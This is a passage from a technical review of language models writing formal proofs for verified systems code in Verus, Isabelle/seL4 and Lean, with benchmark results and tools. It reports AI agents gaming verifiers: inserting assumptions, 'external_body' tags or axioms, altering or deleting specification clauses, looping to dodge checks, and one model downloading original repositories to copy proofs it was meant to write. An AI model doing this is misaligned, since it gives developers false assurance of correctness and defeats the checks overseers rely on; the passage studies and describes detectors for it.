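The models could have seen most of these projects in training, but Atmosphere is the exception. Its developers gave the team the code in late November 2025, before it was public and about two months after Sonnet 4.5 was released. Sonnet 4.5 proved 83 percent of the Atmosphere tasks, slightly more than its average for all the systems, so memory of published proofs cannot explain much of its overall result. Sampled model-written proofs for the other projects also differed from the human-written ones.

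Atmosphere also had lemmas that nobody had proved yet, including ten of the 13 in one file. Sonnet 4.5 completed the file in 12 minutes for $11, but it changed five of the specifications. In one of them, the developers had stated that once the first element of a non-empty sequence is removed, the rest does not contain that element. After Verus rejected several proofs, Sonnet 4.5 found the counterexample [1, 1], which still contains 1 after its first element is removed. It added the condition that the sequence has no duplicates. The developers confirmed that all five specifications had needed changes.

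The team found another 25 functions with incomplete proofs elsewhere in Atmosphere. Sonnet 4.5 completed 23 of them, taking an average of 13.5 minutes and costing an average of $8.45. The abstract's claim that the model proved over 90 percent of tasks that experts had not finished is based on these functions and the ten lemmas.

That claim is accurate, but for 17 of the 25 functions the developers had already written most of the proof, leaving one or two steps as assumptions. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of these when it could see the partial proofs, but only 6 without them. It would therefore have proved about 13 of the 25 without the developers' help. That success rate is well below its rate on the finished part of Atmosphere, perhaps because people tend to leave the hardest proofs until last. The result is strong evidence against memorisation, since no complete proof existed to memorise. It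 also shows that a model can often finish a proof when an engineer is stuck on the last step.

### Detecting proofs that cheat

Verus has counterparts to Isabelle's `sorry`, which an agent can use to make Verus accept a file without a complete proof. `assume(P)` makes Verus take P as true, and the tag `external_body` makes it trust a whole function without checking it. An agent can also declare a new axiom, or change the code or the specification until Verus accepts the file, as GPT-4o sometimes did on small programs.

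Like AutoVerus's checker, VeruSAGE's compares the output with the original and rejects all these changes. In a version of the experiment where the agents could not run the checker, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14 percent of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 on 7 percent and GPT-5 on 2 percent. When the prompt told them to run it before finishing, all three rates fell below 1.5 percent. Most of the remaining cases came from agents that could not find a proof and marked the missing part with an assumption. VeruSAGE's checker also sometimes rejected correct proofs.

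Public benchmark scores need the same protection. Microsoft's *Submit Your Results*, which sets the rules for a leaderboard that includes these tasks, bans such shortcuts and provides for spot checks. The leaderboard labels a result "verified" only if the maintainers have reproduced it.

Stronger models still need checkers. Silva and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna on Verus projects in 2026, and their checker flagged shortcuts in 13 percent of Sol's attempts and 24 percent of Luna's. In one case, Luna proved one of the two facts stated in a trusted lemma and deleted the other. After the checker flagged this, Luna restored the deleted fact and proved both. Most flagged attempts ended with a real proof in place of the shortcut.

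This kind of checker cannot detect copied proofs, because they are valid. In an early run with internet access, Sol downloaded the original repositories in 11 attempts and copied the proofs it was supposed to write. Silva and colleagues discarded that run and cut off the network.

### Filling in a proof and designing a verified system

Like the FSCQ and Verdi tests, VeruSAGE-Bench tests only whether models can fill in proofs that are known to exist. Designing a verified system, as the IDS agents partly did, also means choosing the data structures, the specification of every function, the invariants and the lemmas, and often revising them. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can break a project's overall goal into good specifications for individual functions or into manageable lemmas.

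In the revised study, the team removed the human-written helper lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them, so the agent had to invent its own or manage without. Sonnet 4.5's success rate on these tasks fell from 71 to 57 percent, and Opus 4.5's only from 92 to 87. The lemmas had helped Sonnet 4.5 considerably, but Opus 4.5 could usually replace them, at an average cost of $52 per task. The exception was again the Anvil controller, where Opus 4.5 proved 41 percent of the tasks without the lemmas, at $96 per task.

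Silva and colleagues tested this more thoroughly on five of the benchmark's projects and one other, TLA-RS, which includes a safety proof for the Raft protocol. They worked in the full repositories and chose targets that no other function calls. These targets include each project's main theorems. For each target they built a series of levels. At the lowest level, one supporting lemma lacked its proof. At higher levels they removed more proofs, then whole lemmas, and at the highest level the agent got the target with no supporting lemmas. Each attempt could cost at most $5.

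Sol reached the highest level for 52 of 60 targets. It succeeded on all 30 from Vest, IronKV and a persistent-memory log, 9 of 10 from Anvil, 8 of 10 from TLA-RS and 5 of 10 from NRKernel. In the solved tasks with deleted lemmas, it restated only 11 percent of the deleted lemmas on average, and in about a third of the tasks it added no lemmas of its own. This suggests that Sol can often find its own way to divide up a proof.

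The same paper reports that Sol reliably solved just 35 percent of the levels. The two figures differ so much because long series count for more in the second. The Anvil theorem with 655 lemmas has 894 levels, about a third of the levels in the sample, and Sol reliably solved only the first 23. Without this theorem, Sol would have reliably solved about 50 percent of the levels. All eight targets that Sol failed to prove from scratch had at least 86 levels.

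The budget partly explains those failures, since 88 of Sol's 107 failed attempts ended when the $5 ran out. Opus 4.5 spent almost 20 times that amount on an average Anvil controller task without lemmas. Luna, whose tokens cost far less, matched Sol's 35 percent at about a fifth of the price. But it often stopped early, and in 17 failed attempts it concluded that the task was impossible, although a proof existed each time.

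Silva and colleagues still cite Opus 4.5's 93.9 percent on the original 849 tasks, which the leaderboard listed in October 2026. That leaves little room for newer models to improve. In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, none of the nine combinations of model and agent solved 37 of the tasks that had their lemmas in place, including 14 from NRKernel, 9 from the Anvil controller and 8 from Atmosphere. Yang and colleagues added the 58 controller tasks without lemmas to these to make a harder benchmark of 95 tasks.

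At $13.65 per task, running Opus 4.5 on all 849 tasks costs about $11,600. This price does not include designing code that can be verified or deciding what to prove about it, so it should not be compared with the years people spent building the eight systems. Even at the highest level of SeVerus, the agent receives finished code in which every function still has its `requires` and `ensures` clauses. Silva and colleagues propose a harder version that would delete these clauses from every function except the target, so the agent would have to write them.

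## Trained provers and proof search on seL4, 2026

The best published results on seL4 in 2026 came from small models trained on seL4's own proofs, whereas large general models did best on systems code in Verus. One group trained a model to write whole proofs with an explanation of each step. It proved 52 percent of its test theorems, but relied on lemmas taken from the human proofs. Another group had a model suggest single steps for a search program, which proved 78 percent of a different set. Most of the theorems behind that result have short proofs.

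### AutoReal: training on explained proofs

Zhang and colleagues published AutoReal in February 2026. For its model, they further trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on seL4.

An seL4 proof script lists commands but not their effects, so training a model only on scripts leaves out why each command was the right one. For each training step from FVELER, Zhang and colleagues gave the original Qwen model the lemma, the command and the proof states before and after it, and had the model explain what the step did. In one example, a step splits a claim about powers of two into the cases n′ = n and n′ < n, and the model's explanation notes that the second case needs its own proof. This produced about 200,000 explained steps. They then trained the model to write entire proofs with such an explanation after each command. The trained model writes each proof in a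 single pass, without receiving the current goals from Isabelle.

The model also receives the relevant proof context, which in the experiments came from the human proofs and so revealed part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues did this to measure proof writing separately from lemma search, and they acknowledge that a person still has to select the context.

The model is small so that companies can run it themselves. A company that verifies a confidential product may not be allowed to send its code to an outside provider. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on one workstation graphics card. Extra proof attempts then require only computing time.

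### Results in ten proof categories

seL4's repository divides its proofs into ten categories and names the important files in each. Zhang and colleagues took the first file listed for each category and tested all its theorems, 660 in total, after removing them from the training data. (In one category the listed files contain no theorems, so they used another file.) A theorem counted as proved if Isabelle accepted at least one of up to 256 attempts.

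| What the proofs concern | Proved | Theorems | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel operations used to set up a system | 89 | 123 | 72% |
| Access control | 47 | 84 | 56% |
| Invariants of the abstract specification | 57 | 105 | 54% |
| Refinement from abstract to executable specification | 26 | 55 | 47% |
| Confidentiality | 101 | 233 | 43% |
| Refinement from executable specification to C | 13 | 46 | 28% |
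| Four other categories | 8 | 14 | 57% |
| All | 341 | 660 | 52% |

The overall rate depends heavily on the confidentiality file, which supplies over a third of the theorems. The rate was 37 percent with only five attempts per theorem. The successful proofs were short, averaging about two steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested training and context separately on the 105 invariant theorems. The original model proved one theorem without the context and 6 with it. The trained model proved 24 without the context and 57 with it, so its success rate falls from 54 percent to 23 percent if nobody selects the lemmas. The test does not show whether the explanations helped, because it includes no model trained on the same proofs without them.

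The explanations may still be useful to people who review the proofs. Zhang and colleagues checked all 670 explanations in the successful proofs and found that 94 were wrong. Of these, 84 were attached to `done`, the command that only closes a finished proof.

The model also proved 243 of 451 theorems (54 percent) from three security projects outside seL4, again with context from the human proofs.

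### Best-first search over proof states

AutoReal has to guess how each command will change the goal. The system that He and colleagues presented at the OSDI conference in July 2026 runs each command and looks at the result. They trained Mistral 7B on 181,887 pairs of a proof state and the step a human took next. The search then works in rounds:

1. It selects up to five unexplored proof states with the highest scores. At first there is only one, the theorem itself.
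2. For each state, the model writes 128 candidate steps. It sees the current goals and assumptions, but not the earlier steps or the source files.
3. Isabelle runs every candidate. If a step leaves no goals, the proof is complete.
4. Fixed rules repair rejected steps. If a tactic does not apply, the program keeps the cited lemmas and tries them with common tactics. If a cited lemma does not exist, it substitutes the available names with the most similar spelling. Isabelle then runs the repaired steps.
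5. Two Isabelle tools look for counterexamples in the new states. QuickCheck tries random values, and Nitpick searches small finite models. The program discards any state with a counterexample, since nobody can prove a false goal, and any state equivalent to one it already has.
6. The program scores the remaining states and starts the next round.

The score is essentially the average log-probability that the model gave to the steps leading to a state:

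score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Suppose the model gives two successive steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The resulting state scores (−0.69 − 1.61)/2 = −1.15. A state reached by a single step with probability 0.3 scores −1.20, so the search expands the two-step state first. If the program added the logarithms without dividing by L, the number of steps, the two-step state would score −2.30 and come second. Dividing keeps the search from always favouring short proofs.

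Filtering can remove a lot of useless work. For a theorem about overflow in signed addition, the model proposed 8,445 steps. About 44 percent led to duplicate states and just over half of the rest led to states with counterexamples, which left about 2,250 steps after filtering.

If the search runs out of budget, the program passes the 16 best states to Sledgehammer. Sledgehammer selects up to 2,048 facts for its external provers and then has to reconstruct their proofs inside Isabelle, so those provers do not become part of the trusted computing base. Calling Sledgehammer on every state would be too slow, but it can often finish a goal that the search has simplified.

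### An example: swapping two capabilities

He and colleagues illustrate the problem with `cap_swap_valid_objs`, a lemma about the function that swaps the capabilities in two slots. In simplified form it reads:

```
{ no dangling pointers;
  c and c' are valid;
  c may go in slot b, and c' may go in slot a }
     cap_swap c a c' b
{ no dangling pointers }
```

The human proof has two commands before the closing `done`. The first replaces `cap_swap` with its definition, which puts c' in slot a and c in slot b, then updates some records. The second alternates between `wp` and the simplifier until no goals remain. It gives `wp` a lemma that storing one valid capability creates no dangling pointers. It also stops the simplifier from splitting every "if" into two cases, which would multiply the goals.

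GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed to prove this lemma, even after several rounds of error messages. One wrote a plausible script that unfolded the definition and ran `wp` without the extra lemma, which left seven goals unproved. The other cited a rule called `hoare_seq_ext`, which does not exist in seL4.

The search can continue after either mistake. If `wp` leaves seven goals, the model can continue from that new proof state. If a step cites `hoare_seq_ext`, which doesn't exist, the repair rules replace it with similar names that do.

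He et al. do not print their system's proof of this lemma, but they show its proofs of two others. The first lemma states that a relation between capabilities is symmetric. The model suggested splitting the proof by the kind of capability, and Sledgehammer then proved the remaining cases. The second lemma is about how the kernel handles memory faults. The human proof is a single command that cites five purpose-built lemmas, while the search found a 29-step proof that uses none of them. Isabelle accepts both, but the longer one would probably be harder to maintain when the kernel changes.

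### Results and ablations

The search proved 2,167 theorems from FVELER's three evaluation sets, or 77.6 percent of those that were still valid. With the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B in place of Mistral 7B, it proved 70.4 percent. Sledgehammer by itself proved 40.3 percent, and Isabelle's simpler automatic tactics proved 5.9 percent.

On the test-hard set, whose sessions the model had not trained on, the rate was 69.8 percent, compared with 79.8 percent on the validation set. Sledgehammer did equally well on both. Training on neighbouring lemmas therefore seems to help the model, but most of its ability carries over to unfamiliar parts of seL4. (The paper also gives 89.0 percent for the ordinary test set, but its count of 811 proofs implies about 82 percent.)

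The search may have had more time than the baselines. He et al. give a two-hour limit for all methods, but they also report that successful proofs took 139 minutes on average and that 80.8 percent of them finished within two hours. If the search did run past the limit, it proved about 63 percent of the theorems within two hours, still far more than Sledgehammer.

The team replaced the trained model with DeepSeek v3.2, a general model, and ran it on 200 randomly chosen theorems to see what each part contributed.

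| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, whole proof | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek with search | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek with search, similar steps and relevant lemmas | 33.0% |
| The same with Sledgehammer | 52.0% |
| Trained model with search and Sledgehammer | 70.0% |

Training the model mattered most. Without Sledgehammer, the search proved 59.8 percent of the theorems with the trained Mistral model and none with the original one. Adding Sledgehammer raised the trained model's result by about 18 percentage points. DeepSeek's 52 percent is less impressive because Sledgehammer alone proves about 40 percent of such theorems.

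The repair rules contributed little. Among 220 theorems for which fewer than 5 percent of the model's steps were valid, the rules let the search prove 26 more, about 1 percent of all theorems tested. The counterexample tools saved time but did not directly raise the success rate.

The system also worked on other Isabelle projects without further training. Its largest improvement over Sledgehammer was on a model of x86 processor instructions, the project most similar to seL4.

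| Project | Theorems | Sledgehammer | Trained model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86 instructions | 86 | 32.6% | 65.1% |
| Floating-point arithmetic | 188 | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| Verification of SAT solvers | 564 | 48.0% | 55.1% |
| Loop invariants from the Code2Inv benchmark | 399 | 12.8% | 22.6% |

### The theorems that remain

The theorems that the search proved account for only 36.2 percent of the lines of human proof in the evaluation sets, and those that Sledgehammer proved by itself account for 15 percent. These totals imply that the human proofs average about three lines for the theorems the search proved and more than 15 for the rest. The search proved about 20 percent of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

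He and colleagues also estimate that their system saves 79.8 percent of experts' proof-writing effort. They measured how much of the start of each human proof the system needed before it could finish the rest, so a proof it finished after the first 30 percent counted as a 70 percent saving. But they averaged over theorems, so a one-line proof counts as much as a 50-line proof. Almost all of the 79.8 percent comes from the 77.6 percent of theorems that needed no human lines. Partial proofs added only about two points, and even with the first 90 percent of each human proof, the system failed on 14 percent of the theorems. The 36.2 percent of lines is a better guide to how much writing the system could save.

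The search tried 7.77 million steps on the 241 validation theorems it failed to prove, or about 32,000 per theorem. Isabelle rejected 70 percent of these steps. Of the errors, 61 percent came from names that did not exist in the context, the same problem GPT-4 had in 2024, and 18 percent came from tactics that did not fit the goal. On the other two sets, 96 percent of the failed searches got more than ten steps deep before the budget ran out. Sledgehammer could not finish any of the failed validation theorems. He and colleagues therefore propose that a stronger model plan the long proofs and divide them into smaller goals, while a small model searches for the individual steps.

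Some of the failures may come from errors in the benchmark. In 23 of the 241 searches, QuickCheck found a real counterexample in at least one state. He et al. suspect that these theorems lost an assumption during extraction from seL4. However, a counterexample partway through a search does not prove this, because a bad proof step can also turn a true goal into a false one.

### Which seL4 results are comparable

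A third system from 2026, PROMISE, searches for proofs without training a model. For each goal, it finds earlier proofs whose goals changed in a similar way, hides their lemma names, and shows the model the remaining pattern of tactics. It separately lists the lemmas available in the current context. Ahn and colleagues tested it on 100 easier and 100 harder theorems. They also tested it on 23 of the hardest kind, but only with a small Qwen model, which proved 7 of them.

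On the other 200 theorems, PROMISE proved 62.5 percent with GPT-3.5-turbo but only 51 percent with the newer GPT-4.1. Ahn and colleagues suggest that their detailed prompt kept the stronger model from using better strategies of its own. They also show that PROMISE's gain did not come only from making more queries. On the easier theorems, the small Qwen model proved 40 percent in 30 independent attempts and 77 percent with PROMISE, which makes about 30 queries per theorem.

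The table gives the main result from each seL4 study between 2024 and 2026.

| Study | Theorems | Model | Budget per theorem | Success rate | Baseline on the same theorems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, 2024 | 340 with human proofs of at most 20 lines | GPT-4 | 5 attempts | 27.1% | GPT-3.5-turbo, 16.8% |
| FVEL, 2024 | 1,077, chosen at random | Llama 3 8B, trained | 1 attempt | 8.2% | Same model untrained, 3.6% |
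| AutoReal, Zhang and colleagues | 660, all those in ten files | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained | 256 attempts, with context from the human proof | 51.7% | None on the full set |
| PROMISE, Ahn and colleagues | 200 at two levels of difficulty | GPT-3.5-turbo | About 30 queries | 62.5% | Selene's method, 28.0% |
| OSDI system, He and colleagues | About 2,790 from FVELER | Mistral 7B, trained | Thousands of steps, then Sledgehammer | 77.6% | Sledgehammer, 40.3% |

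Only comparisons within a row are safe, and even those may involve unequal budgets. The choice of theorems and the test setup can affect scores a lot. Selene's method scored 5.6 percent in He and colleagues' test, but 38.5 percent when Ahn and colleagues ran their own version of it with GPT-4.1 and five attempts.

Zhang and colleagues present AutoReal's 51.7 percent as a large improvement on Selene's 27.1, although they say the two are difficult to compare directly. With five attempts, as in Selene, AutoReal's rate was 37.1 percent. AutoReal was also given the relevant lemmas, which Selene's main test did not supply. But Selene left out the longest proofs. AutoReal may well be better, but it is unclear from these numbers by how much.

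The figures also don't show that the OSDI system is better than AutoReal or PROMISE, because neither study reports how many of its theorems Sledgehammer can prove. If Sledgehammer could prove 40 percent of those theorems too, many of the ones AutoReal and PROMISE proved would be theorems that seL4's engineers can already prove automatically.

The table also lacks a current general-purpose agent. He and colleagues tested frontier models on only one lemma, about swapping capabilities, and those models could not run Isabelle themselves. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, to prove whole lemmas in Rocq without specialised search, and reports better results than purpose-built systems. There seems to be no comparable published test on seL4's proofs. Given how well Opus 4.5 did on Verus projects, current models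 can probably exceed 77.6 percent on seL4. An agent would still have to cope with slow checking, since a single step in the C refinement proof can take more than a minute to process.

### What seL4's engineers are automating

seL4's own engineers have recently extended its proofs to many more machines, apparently without language models. The kernel ran on 29 hardware platforms, but its proofs covered only five, because they depended on details such as the addresses of a board's devices. Even a simple change required a proof expert. At the seL4 Summit (2025), Gerwin Klein of the verification company Proofcraft reported that the verified share of Arm platforms had risen from 13 to 90 percent in a year.

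Proofcraft achieved this by making the proofs more general. To take an invented example, a proof that assumes the kernel's memory starts at address 0x80000000 would fail for a board where the memory starts elsewhere. If the proof assumes only that the address is a multiple of the page size, it covers every board that meets this condition, and a program can check the condition for each new board. During the same year, the existing proofs held for one new platform without any work by proof engineers. General proofs avoid most of the repairs that an AI prover could otherwise make to the old proofs for each board.

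Ryan Barry of Proofcraft described extending the security proofs to 64-bit Arm processors at the seL4 Summit (2026). On these processors, data from virtual processors and floating-point units can stay in hardware registers when the kernel switches between programs. Proving that no program learns another's secrets this way required new techniques. The benchmarks do not test this kind of work, because they start from lemmas that people have already stated and proved.

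Agents are beginning to help with the programs that run on top of seL4. HAMR, a set of tools developed mainly at Kansas State University, starts from a model of a system's components and their contracts, which state what each component may assume and must guarantee. A contract might require a heater controller to switch the heater off above a certain temperature. HAMR generates the code that connects the components on seL4, and developers write the rest. For components in Rust, it also turns the contracts into Verus specifications and into checks for testing.

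At the 2026 summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described an agent framework for HAMR that is still in development. Agents can use its tools to write models, contracts and component code, then test and verify the result. At points in the workflow, people make design decisions, check that the contracts match their intent, and audit the work. Hatcliff's abstract mentions experiments on example systems for autonomous vehicles but gives no success rates. The agents do not need to change the kernel or its proofs, because seL4 already isolates the components from one another.

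## Training data, counterexamples and a Lean backend for Verus, 2026

Small trained models have probably done well on seL4 partly because it has so many proofs to learn from. Verus is much newer. Almost all the open-source systems verified with it belong to the eight projects in VeruSAGE-Bench, which total less than 200,000 lines, according to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026). The paper predicts that the total will stay below a million lines for the next couple of years, too little to train a language model.

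Verus also gives a model little information when a proof fails, because its error messages do not explain why Z3 failed. Liu and colleagues list possible causes, including a missing assertion, an unstable pattern for a "for all" statement and a change in Verus itself.

Three projects in 2026 each changed a different part of proving Verus code. VeruSyn trains a cheap model on generated programs, ExVerus gives a model concrete values for which its proof fails, and Vermilion lets people and models prove Verus's proof obligations in Lean.

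### VeruSyn: 6.9 million generated programs

Earlier training sets for Verus started from existing programs, which limited their size. SAFE has about 10,000 verified programs, drawn from a collection of 21,000 small ones, and AlphaVerus began with 247 programs in Dafny, another verification language. These sets also used a narrow range of Verus features. Of the 20 features the VeruSyn team listed, 16 appear in more than 0.5 percent of VeruSAGE-Bench tasks, but only four appear that often in SAFE and five in AlphaVerus.

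VeruSyn has a model invent the programs as well. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B on SAFE, using prompts that end with an unproved program, then gave it the opening of such a prompt without the program. The model continued by writing a new program with a specification, followed by the same program with a proof. Duplicates became more common over time, so the team stopped when they made up 95 percent of the latest 500 programs.

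This method alone produces varied programs that use few Verus features. Experts therefore wrote nearly 1,000 short examples, each showing one point from the Verus tutorial, and the model wrote 2,000 variations on each. The experts then added examples for features that were still rare.

The team ran Verus on all the distinct programs and let the model try once to repair each failure. They then trained a new generator on the results and repeated the process. The share of distinct, freely invented programs that were verified rose from about a quarter in the first round to more than four-fifths in the second. In total, the models wrote 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million were distinct and 7.7 million passed. An incompatible Verus release in autumn 2025 reduced that to 6.9 million.

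Since these programs are mostly short, the team also recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as a coding agent on 2,000 of the generated programs and on 289 tasks from three of the VeruSAGE-Bench systems. The recordings include its reasoning, its edits and Verus's output. The successful runs provided 4,557 training examples.

### Cheating in the training data

When a generator is trained on its own output, a bogus proof that passes the filter becomes training data, and the next model can learn to write more like it. VeruSyn therefore rejects proofs that change the specification or add assumptions, as VeruSAGE's checker does. In one rejected lemma, the model had deleted the word `ensures`. This turned the conclusions into extra preconditions, so the lemma assumed what it was supposed to prove.

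Another trick was to put an infinite loop just before a function returns. Code after the loop never runs, so Verus accepted any claim about the result. Verus now prevents this by requiring a `decreases` clause on loops, which is the change that broke AutoVerus's fixed examples.

These checks stop a model from making a specification trivial, but a program whose specification was trivial from the start would pass all of them. The figure of 6.9 million is therefore a poor measure of how much the proofs establish. A better test is whether a model trained on them can prove specifications that people wrote.

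### What the training changed

The team fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for about 50 hours on 32 GPUs. They tested it on Verus-Bench and on the 560 VeruSAGE-Bench tasks from systems that had not supplied agent records. Each model worked without a coding agent and had 100 attempts per task, then up to 500 repair attempts.

| Model | Small programs | Systems tasks | Cost per systems task |
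|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no Verus training | 14% | 19% | – |
| Qwen, trained on SAFE | 70% | 11% | – |
| Qwen, generated programs only | 84% | 20% | – |
| Qwen, agent records only | 58% | 41% | – |
| Qwen, both | 83% | 49% | $0.61 |
| o4-mini | 17% | 24% | $16.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 54% | $39.24 |

Training on the millions of generated programs alone barely changed the success rate on systems tasks. Training on the 4,557 agent records more than doubled it, and adding the generated programs raised it by another eight percentage points. For small programs, the generated data mattered most. Training on the agent records cut the single-attempt success rate on small programs from 57 to 18 percent, though the rate recovered with more attempts.

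In the VeruSyn paper, the trained Qwen model costs 2 percent as much as Sonnet 4.5, but that comparison samples hundreds of proofs from Sonnet, which is an expensive way to use it. The VeruSAGE results imply that Sonnet 4.5, working as an ordinary coding agent, proved about 83 percent of the same 560 tasks at about $5.35 each. The Qwen model costs about a ninth of that and proves far fewer. VeruSyn's comparison also counted 47 tasks as failures for every model because they were too long for Qwen. Qwen's skill on systems code comes largely from records of Sonnet's work. Still, the Qwen model is small enough for a company to run on its own machines, as is AutoReal's model for seL4.

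### ExVerus: values that break the proof

When a formula is false, an SMT solver can in principle return a *counterexample*, a set of values that make it false. This rarely works with Verus. Yang, Sun and colleagues give the example of a short function that finds the largest number in an array. Verus turned a failed proof of this function into a 7,083-line query. Z3 returned "unknown" and produced a 3,130-line log, in which the array had 1,681 entries, most of them without values. Verus's developers have decided to drop support for counterexamples because the values were misleading.

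ExVerus has a language model write a much smaller query, a short Python script for Z3 that encodes only the failing obligation. The model keeps the program's variable names and may simplify the problem, for instance by fixing the array's length at two. For the same function, Z3 then returned the array [−1, −1] with i = 1 and max = 0.

The model's translation may be wrong, so ExVerus uses Verus to check counterexamples to loop invariants. It copies the loop body into a separate function, inserts the counterexample's values, and turns the invariants into assertions before and after the body. If the error was that the loop fails to preserve an invariant, the values must satisfy the assertions before the body and violate one after it.

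ExVerus calls the model again to judge whether the program can reach the state in the counterexample. If the state is reachable, the invariant is false, and ExVerus replaces or relaxes it. If not, the invariant may be true but too weak, and ExVerus strengthens it. The model writes several candidate repairs, and ExVerus keeps the one that rules out the most counterexamples. It repeats this for up to ten rounds.

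### A true invariant that is too weak

The following invented function returns the position of the largest entry in an array.

```
fn index_of_max(a: &Vec<i32>) -> (r: usize)
    requires a.len() > 0,
    ensures
        r < a.len(),
        forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==> a[k] <= a[r as int],
{
    let mut best: usize = 0;
    let mut max: i32 = a[0];
    let mut i: usize = 1;
    while i < a.len()
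        invariant
            i <= a.len(),
            best < a.len(),
            forall|k: int| 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= a[best as int],
        decreases a.len() - i,
    {
        if a[i] > max {
            max = a[i];
            best = i;
        }
        i = i + 1;
    }
    best
}
```

The last invariant is that none of the first i entries exceeds `a[best]`. This is true on every pass, but Verus reports that the loop does not preserve it, because Verus checks the loop body for all values that satisfy the invariants, and no invariant includes `max`.

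When a = [3, 4], i = 1, best = 0 and max = 9, the invariants hold, since the only entry checked so far is `a[0]` itself. The loop body compares 4 with 9, leaves `best` at 0 and sets `i` to 2. The invariant now requires 4 ≤ 3, which is false. A real run never reaches this state, because `max` always equals an entry of the array. The fix is therefore to strengthen the invariant rather than replace it, because the `ensures` clause depends on it.

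One candidate invariant is `max <= a[best as int]`, which rules out the state above. But it allows a = [3, 1], i = 1, best = 0 and max = 0. Since 1 is greater than 0, the body sets `best` to 1, and the invariant then requires 3 ≤ 1, which is false. Adding `max == a[best as int]` instead rules out both states and completes the proof, because if `a[i]` is greater than `max`, it is greater than all the earlier entries, and otherwise it is at most `a[best]`.

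ExVerus fixed slightly more proofs when given more counterexamples. Yang, Sun and colleagues tested it on 187 proofs that each needed a change to just one invariant, and allowed one repair attempt. It fixed 106 with ten counterexamples and 100 with one.

### ExVerus compared with simpler repair

The next table gives success rates with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the "error messages" column, the model simply received Verus's message and tried again.

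| Programs | Tasks | Error messages | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus-Bench | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| Translated from Dafny | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| HumanEval programming problems | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| LeetCode programming problems | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |

AutoVerus was at a disadvantage because, as in the KVerus tests, it ran on a newer version of Verus than it was built for. The comparison with plain error messages is fairer, and there ExVerus solved seven more tasks on Verus-Bench, eight more on HumanEval and one more on LeetCode. Sonnet did no better on HumanEval with counterexamples than with error messages alone when the team left out the validation and the targeted repairs, so most of the benefit seems to come from those two steps.

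The cost saving also depends on the model. ExVerus cost 4 cents per task with DeepSeek-V3.1. With GPT-4o, it was cheaper than AutoVerus (42 cents against 69) but slightly slower.

ExVerus can check counterexamples only for loop invariants, and systems code has few loops. To see whether counterexamples could still help with such code, the ExVerus team returned to an Anvil controller task that Sonnet 4.5 had failed as a coding agent. The task was to prove that once an object being processed has no deletion timestamp, this stays true forever. The agent had left the central step empty and, after more than 16 minutes, concluded that the proof was impossible. A second run also failed. The team then told the agent to write a counterexample to the failing step. While doing this, the agent noticed that it had never used a known fact about scheduled objects, and it then finished the proof. The "counterexample"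 did not refute the step, which was true. Writing it apparently helped by making the agent spell out a concrete case, but one selected success is weak evidence that the method would help in general.

### Vermilion: Verus obligations in Lean

Counterexamples cannot solve the problem when an obligation is true but Z3 fails to prove it. Suppose a program stores an image of height h and width w in one array, and Z3 times out on the obligation that the pixel in row i and column j lies inside it:

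i·w + j < h·w, given i < h and j < w.

After a timeout, the developer has to guess which hint would help. In a proof assistant, the developer can prove i·w + j < (i + 1)·w from j < w, see that only (i + 1)·w ≤ h·w remains, and prove that from i < h. For the weak invariant above, Lean could show the remaining goal a[i] ≤ a[best] next to the assumption a[i] ≤ max, which makes it easier to see that the invariant doesn't relate max to a[best]. A language model can also use this information, as in the search over seL4 proof states.

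Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore and co-founder of the verification company &Truth, announced Vermilion on September 28, 2026, and published a blog post about it, *The Vermilion Experiment*, in October. Vermilion, which Sergey describes as an experimental project that took two weekends, turns Verus's proof obligations into readable Lean theorems. Users can prove these with an SMT solver, Lean's automatic tactic `grind`, lemmas from Lean's mathematics library, an AI system or by hand. Sergey's group had already combined these methods in *Velvet* (Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues, 2026), but Velvet programs are written in Lean. Vermilion makes them available for Rust code with Verus specifications. In the announcement, Sergey presents Vermilion as a tool and reports no verified systems or success rates.

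A Lean proof can also take Z3 out of the trusted computing base, because Lean's small kernel checks every step. The translation from Rust into Lean still has to be correct.

The disadvantage is that Lean's automation proves fewer obligations of this kind. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), Sergey reports that many small tests of specifications could be proved in Lean only by hand or with an AI agent, and that both were orders of magnitude slower than an SMT-based verifier. A budget that covered dozens of tests in Dafny was enough for only three or four in Lean.

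Rust-Prover, a separate tool, also translates Rust code and its specifications into Lean, where tactics and agents write the proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that it proved all 1,325 theorems for the 1,007 problems in VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive-programming tasks with Verus specifications. Because the theorems are about the Lean translations, the team ran the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and checked the restated specifications with tests or by review. The benchmark does not cover systems code, and the result does not show how the same agents would have done in Verus.

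### Changing the model, the feedback or the verifier

The change that helps depends on why proofs fail. A cheaper model helps when many attempts are likely to include a correct proof, since Verus can reject the bad ones with little computation. Better feedback helps when the model's proofs are based on a mistake about the program, and it works with any model and needs no training. A different verifier is most useful when the model or the engineer can explain why the obligation is true but cannot get Z3 to accept it.

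VeruSyn has the strongest evidence on systems code, but Opus 4.5 has since done far better on VeruSAGE-Bench with unmodified Verus and its usual error messages. The main argument for a small trained model is therefore that it is cheaper and can be run privately.

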